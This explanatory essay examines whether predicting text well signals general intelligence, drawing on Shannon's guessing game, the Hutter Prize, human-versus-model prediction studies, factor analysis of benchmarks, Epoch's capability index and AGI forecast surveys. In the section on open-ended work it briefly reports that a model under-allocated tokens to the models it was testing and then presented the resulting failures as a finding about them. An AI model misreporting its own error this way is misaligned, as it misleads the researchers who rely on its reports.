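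Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can multiply 59 by 61 and put the product first, but a model predicting the text has to work out the factors from 3,599. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product. Yudkowsky also mentioned the results sections of scientific papers, which depend on how the experiments came out as well as on the writer. He concluded that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human.

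This is a very good argument against a ceiling at human level. We can infer much less from it about any particular model, as several people pointed out in the comments. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, noted that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but we can't judge their intelligence by how hard that is.

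Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that prediction could in the limit produce something much smarter than people. But he compared the argument about difficulty to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder in a sense than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can win a third of the time by guessing at random. Similarly, a model that never learns to factor large numbers can predict text almost as well as one that does, because so few web pages list them.

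Christiano thought the more useful question was how models get their abilities. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, the model owes part of its ability to copying human reasoning, and we can't infer that ability from the difficulty of prediction. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so only experiments could settle the question.

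### Whether errors accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that generating text one token at a time is fundamentally unreliable. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states the argument simply. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that a model gets n tokens in a row right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 200 correct tokens is about 13%. The problem could be worse, because after a mistake the model must continue from text unlike what it saw in training.

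A common reply to LeCun's argument is that any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token predictions. This is true, but it shows only that an ideal predictor would not have the problem. A better reply is that the formula assumes a single correct text and no way to recover from a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a system can check its work and go back. If it repairs 19 of every 20 errors, the chance of a correct result after 200 tokens rises from 13% to 90%. Reasoning models are strong evidence against the simple version of LeCun's argument, because they write much longer texts than models that answer at once, yet do better on hard problems.

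Bachmann and Nagarajan think the more serious trouble can arise in training. They tested models on a map shaped like a star, with several paths of equal length leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the route from the center. This is easy if it works backwards from the goal. But during training, the model receives the correct route up to each step before it predicts the next one. After the first step, it can look up which point is connected to the last one, so it gets nearly every step right without planning. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the model doesn't learn it.

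Both types of network tested failed on new maps of the same kind. This is a small example of the rare-token problem. With five paths of ten steps each, a model that guesses the first step and gets the rest right has an average loss of 0.23 bits per token, but it takes the wrong path four times out of five. Training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

Reinforcement learning should help too, because the reward can depend on whether the model reaches the goal. The New Atlantis argues that the more companies use this technique, the less accurate it is to call language models next-word predictors. That also makes the models' successes weaker evidence about what can be learned from predicting text alone.

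## Experiments: people and machines compared at predicting text

Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor of text would do, but researchers have been measuring how well people do since about 1950. Machines roughly matched people before general-purpose models became common, so we can check what other abilities those machines had.

### Guessing letters and betting on them

The standard measurement is a game that Claude Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A player reads the start of an unfamiliar passage, reduced to 26 letters and spaces, and guesses the next character until the guess is right, then moves on to the following one. In one passage of 102 characters, the player guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

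To turn these counts into bits, Shannon imagined that the player had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could recover the whole passage from just the counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on). The counts therefore contain all the information in the text, and since most of them are 1, they compress well.

However, the counts don't reveal how confident the player was. Suppose a player gets 80% of characters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. Perhaps every character was an 80–20 choice, which costs 0.72 bits each. Or perhaps the player was certain about 60% of the characters and evenly torn between two options for the rest, which costs an average of only 0.4 bits. The counts would be the same either way, so they can only give a range. If qᵢ is the share of characters that take i guesses, the range runs from

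Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i  to  Σ qᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ).

In Shannon's experiment, a player who could see the previous 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100, and the estimated entropy of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The experiment was small, and Shannon's wife was the only player, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019).

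In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets, which do reveal confidence. The player divides all of their money among the 27 possible characters, and the stake on the right one pays 27 times over. Someone who always puts half their money on the right character multiplies it by 13.5 each time. If a player turns one dollar into S dollars over n characters, their predictions cost

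log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n

bits per character, which is 1 bit for this player. Twelve people bet on a passage from the same biography of Thomas Jefferson that Shannon had used, and scored between 1.29 and 1.90. Combining their bets gave a figure of 1.25 to 1.35, according to Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*.

Mahoney thinks that betting makes people look worse at prediction than they are, because they overrate unlikely outcomes, as buyers of lottery tickets do. He instead had programs play Shannon's guessing game. He could calculate each program's true number of bits per character and see where it fell within the range estimated from the program's guesses. Assuming that people's true number falls in a similar place within their range, he concluded in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that the entropy of English is probably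 less than about 1.0 to 1.1 bits per character.

Ren and colleagues repeated the guessing game with 683 people online, who made 172,954 predictions. The lowest upper limit they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, with about 70 characters of context, and they estimated that it would fall to 1.22 with unlimited context. They also tried the betting version, but most players gave up. People's performance is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, which matters for any claim that a machine has matched it.

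### The "threshold for artificial intelligence"

Some people thought it would be significant if a program matched humans at predicting text. Kontoyiannis quotes Cover as saying that when a computer compresses text as well as the best human, "we should say that the machine understands the text." At the time, the best programs needed at least 1.46 bits per character. Kontoyiannis thought people were ahead because they understand what they read and can follow a plot for hundreds of pages, while programs looked back only a few characters. A few years later, in *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney plotted the performance of more than 30 language models against their size, compared the results with Shannon's range, and wrote that the AI problem seemed "close to being solved".

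In 2006 Marcus Hutter, the theorist behind AIXI, began offering prize money to anyone who could beat the record for compressing the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists these records, among others:

| Date | File | Total size in bytes | Bits per character |
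|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 (before the prize) | 100 MB | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| September 2006 | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
| May 2007 | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
| September 2024 | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

In July 2007 the technology site Slashdot ran an item called *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*. Baldrson, the reader who wrote it, reported that Alexander Rhatushnyak's latest record was within 1% of "the threshold for artificial intelligence", meaning the 1.3 bits per character at the top of Shannon's range. The gap was actually about 1.4%, and Rhatushnyak closed it in 2009 with a decompressor of 16,720 bytes, about the length of a 3,000-word essay. The program could only compress text, and nobody thought it was intelligent.

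It may not have matched people either. Shannon's player guessed letters in ordinary prose, whereas the Wikipedia file also has capitals, punctuation, links and formatting codes. Some of this is easier to predict than prose and some, such as user IDs, is harder. Mahoney estimated 1 bit per character for plain English and about 0.25 more for capitals and punctuation, which gives a threshold of 1.25. The 2017 program beat that threshold, but the 2009 program did not. However, nobody had measured how well people predict this file, and if people are near the bottom of Shannon's range, both programs were still far behind.

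These doubts make it hard to say when compressors overtook people, but they don't make the idea of a threshold any more plausible. If approaching human performance meant approaching AI, a program that scored within a few percent of a plausible human result should have shown some sign of it. Mahoney had been more careful than Baldrson and never promised that his benchmark would lead to AI.

The prize moved to a gigabyte of Wikipedia in 2020. The current record of 0.886 bits per character isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a longer file gives a program more to learn from. Mahoney's own benchmark uses the same gigabyte without the prize's hardware limits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry from Tufa Labs, the company that won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, that compressed the file to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per character. It uses a transformer with 163 million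 parameters that keeps learning as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same learning in the same order, so the compressed file doesn't have to include the finished network. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that this takes two powerful Nvidia chips about a week, and that a dozen programs combining several methods can compress the file further.

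Gwern's essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the contest has had almost no influence on mainstream AI in 20 years because it adds the size of the program to the size of the compressed text. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its extra size, and the contest supplies one gigabyte. Gwern would rather test models on future Wikipedia edits, which no model can have memorized.

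This criticism is correct about the prize as a guide to building AI. But the prize's rules penalize built-in knowledge and limit the training text, which is close to what Chollet recommended for measuring intelligence. Narrow programs still win because the prize tests only one task.

### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that compared people and machines on the same text. Neither Shannon nor Hutter had made this comparison.

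In one, 60 people visited a website that showed them random passages from web pages, one token at a time. They guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after that. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right about 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every one of the participants. (People score much lower here than in Shannon's game because tokens are often whole words. Anyone can guess the letter after "elepha", but the word after "I saw an" is much harder.)

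Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and all of them scored between 26% and 32%. The researchers also checked whether some of the models had memorized the passages. These models were about equally accurate on text from their training data and on text held back from it, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

A more serious concern is that tokens are unnatural units for people because they may split a word in an unexpected place. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people had struggled with word fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which give models an advantage. So the headline figures probably overstate how much better the models are at predicting ordinary words.

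Language models learn to give every possible token a probability, not just to guess the most likely one. Researchers often score these probabilities by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

No one can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the other experiment estimated people's perplexity from simpler questions:

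1. A participant read a passage of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real one, and a small language model, GPT-2 small, had generated the other.
2. The participant chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. This shows how many times likelier they thought one was than the other.
3. The researchers combined these ratios into a probability for the real token. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the real one three times as likely as the second and six times as likely as the third. Its probability would be 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1/6), or about 67%.
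4. With 50,000 tokens, they could ask about only a few of the alternatives. They therefore used ones that the small model considered likely, and weighted the answers to correct for having chosen them in this way.

The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The method tends to underestimate perplexity, which makes people look better at the task than they are. But it also penalizes anyone who is bad at stating probabilities, and some participants found the scoring confusing. The experiment used only 120 passages, and the calculation assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities. The results are decent evidence that people are worse than a small model at this task, but they don't reliably show how much worse.

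Before this, a commonly cited comparison had put people far ahead, with a perplexity of 12 compared with GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 study whose participants rated how human sentences sounded, rather than predicting text. The figure came from fitting a curve that related such ratings to the perplexity of some weak language models, then extending it far beyond the data to the rating that human writing received. OpenAI had also given a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on a special set of passages, without citing a source. Goldstein and others published a better comparison in 2022, which agrees with the new results. On a podcast transcript, the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2's guesses were right 36% of the time.

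People lost to GPT-2 at predicting text even though they write much better than it does. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Predicting web text also requires a lot of trivia, such as which surnames usually follow a particular first name.

Models now also have the long memory that Kontoyiannis considered a human advantage. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the models scored within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and they kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters. People in Ren's experiment improved up to about 100 characters, but nobody has tested people with thousands of characters of context.

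GPT-Neo-125M predicts text as well as people do, at least when measured by guessing tokens, but it can barely write a coherent page. Matching people at this task therefore doesn't require human-level intelligence. The claim has held up much better when read as being about methods, because larger networks trained in the same way became today's general-purpose models.

### What better prediction brought

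GPT-3 guessed tokens almost twice as accurately as people. It could also translate, answer questions and write passable prose without special training for each, a range that no earlier program had. But it solved none of the ARC puzzles, which most people find easy. Learning to predict text much better than people therefore gave it many abilities, but not all the ones people have.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, found that language models that compressed unfamiliar text better also had higher average benchmark scores. Across many models, the relationship was close to a straight line, so equal reductions in the number of bits used went with about equal gains in average score.

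This is good evidence that prediction loss measures something useful. But a straight line for the average can hide sudden jumps on particular tasks, such as the proofs that depend on a few rare tokens. Larger models trained on more text also improve at many things at once, so the correlation alone can't show that better prediction caused the other improvements. The correlation holds among language models trained on broad collections of text, but it doesn't extend to the Hutter Prize winners, which compress Wikipedia extremely well and would score nothing on any of the benchmarks.

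Skill at predicting text may also not extend to other kinds of data. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues asked language models for formulas that would reproduce short strings of zeros and ones. A correct formula could earn full credit if it captured a real pattern, a tenth if it only listed the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it copied the string. The researchers reduced the credit for formulas that weren't compact. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1 because it listed positions every time. Scores rose when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers, and the researchers attribute the rise to memory of familiar sequences.

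The test can't support the researchers' conclusion that AI can progress further only by adding symbolic methods. The perfect score belongs to their own method, which looks for short programs that produce the string and also supplies the measure of compactness. The models they list date from 2025 or earlier. Most importantly, the researchers did not give the test to people and do not necessarily expect people to do well on it, so a low score can't show that a model lacks something people have.

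The link between loss and ability has also become harder to interpret because companies now train models with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text. This later training can greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and can even make those predictions worse.

In tests by Scheibner and colleagues, for example, Qwen3 8B predicted web text almost exactly as well as Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B when given more than about 1,000 characters of context. Yet Qwen3 has several times as many parameters and is far better at mathematics and programming, probably because so much of its training was aimed at those subjects. The three models' losses on web text alone would give no reason to expect this difference.

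## Statistical studies: does skill at one task go with skill at others?

Language models that predict text better also tend to do better on many other tests. People show a similar pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Later researchers found the same pattern with many sets of tests and in many countries. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, influences all the scores. In this statistical sense, general intelligence is whatever makes the scores rise and fall together, not the range of things someone can do.

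Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. It could be a single property of the brain, such as processing speed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it need not be, because every test draws on many small abilities and any two tests are likely to share some. On either view, a person's score on one test helps to predict their scores on others.

### Why the same test can mean different things

How well it predicts them depends on who takes the tests. Suppose that 100 people and 100 narrow programs each take a chess test and a vocabulary test, with these invented results:

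| | Pass both | Pass chess only | Pass vocabulary only | Pass neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Narrow programs | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In both groups, half pass the vocabulary test. Among those who pass the chess test, 80% of the people also pass vocabulary, but none of the programs do. People have similar brains and usually some schooling, whereas separate teams built the programs, each for one job. When Hofstadter and Kasparov guessed what a champion chess computer would be like, they in effect used the pattern among people to predict the pattern among programs.

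General-purpose models are a third population. Nobody could have worked out their correlations from the other two, so researchers have had to measure them.

### Counting the abilities behind the scores

The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among the tests. A close relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the test takers differ most, and calculates how much of all the variation it captures. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, this first component's share is

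(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k.

For five tests, that is 20% if the tests are unrelated, 60% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 1.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues were the first to try factor analysis on language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They found three factors in the scores of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample, 591 models and 12 tests, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 50% they considered typical for people. They called it "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their tests were rather similar, which probably inflated the figure, and they thought true AGI should show up in spatial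 tests as well as verbal ones.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used this pattern and data from about 100 public models to show that scores on simple tests could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps.

More recent studies mostly find that one factor dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), however, splits broad abilities such as language understanding into several distinct skills. Some of this disagreement comes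 from the choice of tests, since a study that includes many tests of reading long documents is more likely to find a separate factor for that skill.

### Why the correlations are so high

A high correlation between test scores can arise just from mixing old and new models. Suppose two models from 2023 score 10 and 30 on one test, and 30 and 10 on another. Two models from 2026 score 70 and 90 on the first test, and 90 and 70 on the second. Within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. Yet the correlation across all four models is 0.8, because the newer models do better on both tests.

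To check for this, Krakauer subtracted each test's average rise over time and compared what was left. The correlations among the five tests then averaged 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So the passage of time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

Model size doesn't explain most of the differences on the general factor either. The number of parameters accounted for only about 25% of them in Ilić and Gignac's data. But size is an incomplete measure of what went into a model, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

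A more serious objection is that most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Two models may be good at both history and chemistry because they were trained on the same pages, not because one ability serves both subjects. Companies also train their models with the well-known benchmarks in mind, which raises many scores at once.

Many models are also closely related. People often make a new public model by giving an existing one a little more training, so a sample of several hundred may contain dozens of near-copies. Counting these as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

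Even if these objections are right, one score can still predict another among models of the kind studied. But the objections make it harder to explain why, which matters for models built in a new way and for new kinds of test.

Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has begun to break up. On four of the tests, the first component's share of the variance was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure is based on only four models. Correlations also usually shrink when the members of a group are about equally good.

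Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. With five tests, the arithmetic alone would give about −0.25, because once we subtract a model's general level, scores above that level on some tests must be balanced by scores below it on others. The negative average is therefore not in itself evidence of specialization. The tests that still go together are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

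### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores roughly follow bell curves, then for any two models, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79).

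Epoch uses this agreement to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models take different tests, and old tests become too easy to tell new models apart, so the index relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a harder new one. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, so we can compare A with C. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks this way.

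The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For instance, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and only 0.08 for WeirdML. A model at 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A model at 140 should score 25% and 39%. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

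*The Epoch Brief*, the organization's newsletter, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on November 11, 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a few days later, is the other model at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Small differences on the scale don't mean much. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166, not 169. The model was the same, but Epoch re-estimates every score as results come in, and it had also changed its statistical method. Epoch's formula can never give exactly 100%, so it counts a perfect score as 99.9%. The results depend on this choice, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. We also don't know whether equal steps on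 the scale are equal improvements, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues about such scales in general. The rise from 150 to 174 could be a larger or smaller gain in ability than the rise from 130 to 150.

### "Claudiness"

A single scale leaves out whatever the benchmarks don't share. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left out, using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variation, much less than in Krakauer's five tests, probably because Epoch's benchmarks were more varied, with tasks that included playing a factory-building game, operating a computer and understanding videos.

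The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and computer use but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect Anthropic's business decision to concentrate on models that write software and carry out tasks, and it does not correspond to any familiar human ability.

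Epoch suggests two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a focus on programming did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

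The difference matters a lot for tasks nobody has trained a model to do. A model with high scores should handle them well in the deep world, but in the contingent world its developer may first have to collect the right training data.

### Ten abilities, measured separately

Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that all models lack, because if every model scores zero on a test, there are no differences to correlate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from a list of human abilities and checking models against each one.

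"A Definition of AGI" defines an AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
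|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
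| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. A person with those two scores would probably have a brain injury. GPT-5 also invented facts too often to earn any of the four points for accurate recall, and it scored zero on visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape.

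Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strength in one ability can hide weakness in another. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work can still use it if someone puts the whole record into its input, but this is expensive and eventually fails as the record grows. The dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 raises much the same question of whether such help should count.

The total is less useful than the profile, because it depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90% if only the first four abilities in the table counted, and 35% if only the other six did. The geometric mean of all ten, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would be zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the underlying theory does not settle how to weight the abilities, adapt human tests to machines or combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues largely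 concede this. They call equal weights one of many reasonable options, note that a model could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

A deeper objection is that the ten abilities on the list are those on which people differ. *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to find tests that cover human intelligence, and that machines may need different ones. Still, a human list is a sensible place to start, because the definition is about whether a machine can match a person.

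### What a high score predicts now

A general-purpose model that does very well on one hard benchmark will probably also beat most older models on other standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. This prediction is useful for general-purpose models, but it would have been a bad one for Deep Blue or the Hutter Prize compressors.

It is much less useful for choosing between the best models. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 in software engineering. In the next generation, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, although Astra leads in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first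 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poor at software engineering.

Epoch proposed testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual, and ARC-AGI-3 came close to being one. GPT-5.6 was very good at the earlier ARC puzzles but did badly at ARC-AGI-3's games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better with the same harness. Either its general ability had improved or OpenAI had trained it on something similar, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

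Predictions also fail for open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either, though they ranked at the top of the index. The index includes some open-ended work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but that benchmark is one of dozens.

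The models did better on clearly defined tasks, and they could succeed at one task but fail at another that looked very similar. Fable 5.1 made basic charts so reliably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when the researchers asked for a designed graphic and supplied many examples of their style, the same model produced a cluttered one that showed too much.

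## Surveys, forecasts and bets that tie tasks to AGI

Few researchers write that a task requires general intelligence, but many more have answered surveys that ask when machines will master particular tasks and when they will be better than people at everything. Someone who gives nearly the same date for both is in effect claiming that the task requires general intelligence, at least in the sense that machines won't master it much earlier.

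### The questions and the dates

The main series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first in 2016, questioning 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The team asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work and cost. They instead asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

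Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reached 2,778 researchers. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used an easier definition, which only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

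| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (over 90% of tasks) | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys also covered single tasks. As a group, AI researchers expected machines to routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish only about two years before they could do "all tasks". In 2016 the forecasts were 43.4 years for the theorems and 45 for all tasks, and in 2023 they were 22 and about 24.

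The 2023 respondents expected a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to be solved even later, in about 2050. These forecasts are consistent because people had failed to solve those problems for decades. A machine could be better than people at mathematics and still need a few more years to solve one.

Another question in 2023 came closer to asking directly which tasks require general intelligence. Respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77.

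### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares some of the 2016 forecasts with what happened. I have shortened the wording of the tasks.

| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A narrow program beat top professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2024 |
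| Beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time | 2022 | A narrow program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not show that it could match the very best |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | About 2023 |
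| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026, at least for problems that people had posed |

Each forecast comes from only 24 to 45 people. Respondents predicted when a task would become *feasible*, which the 2023 survey explained as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A success therefore shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps earlier, but the lack of a success is much weaker evidence that it was not feasible, since the labs may have prioritized other work over a task such as winning at StarCraft.

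Even so, the errors follow a pattern that pessimism about AI alone doesn't explain. The forecasts for translation, essays and simple code were off by about three years. The two for advanced mathematics were too late by about 24 and 33 years, while those for laundry and LEGO were too early. The researchers expected machines to fold shirts long before they could do advanced mathematics, but machines did the mathematics first.

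The full wording of the task in the last row required the machine to think of the theorems as well as prove them. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, but people had chosen most of them.

One item from the 2016 survey that is still open concerns how efficiently a program learns, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Respondents gave 2034 as the date when a program would beat the best Go players after practicing on only as many games as those players had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million.

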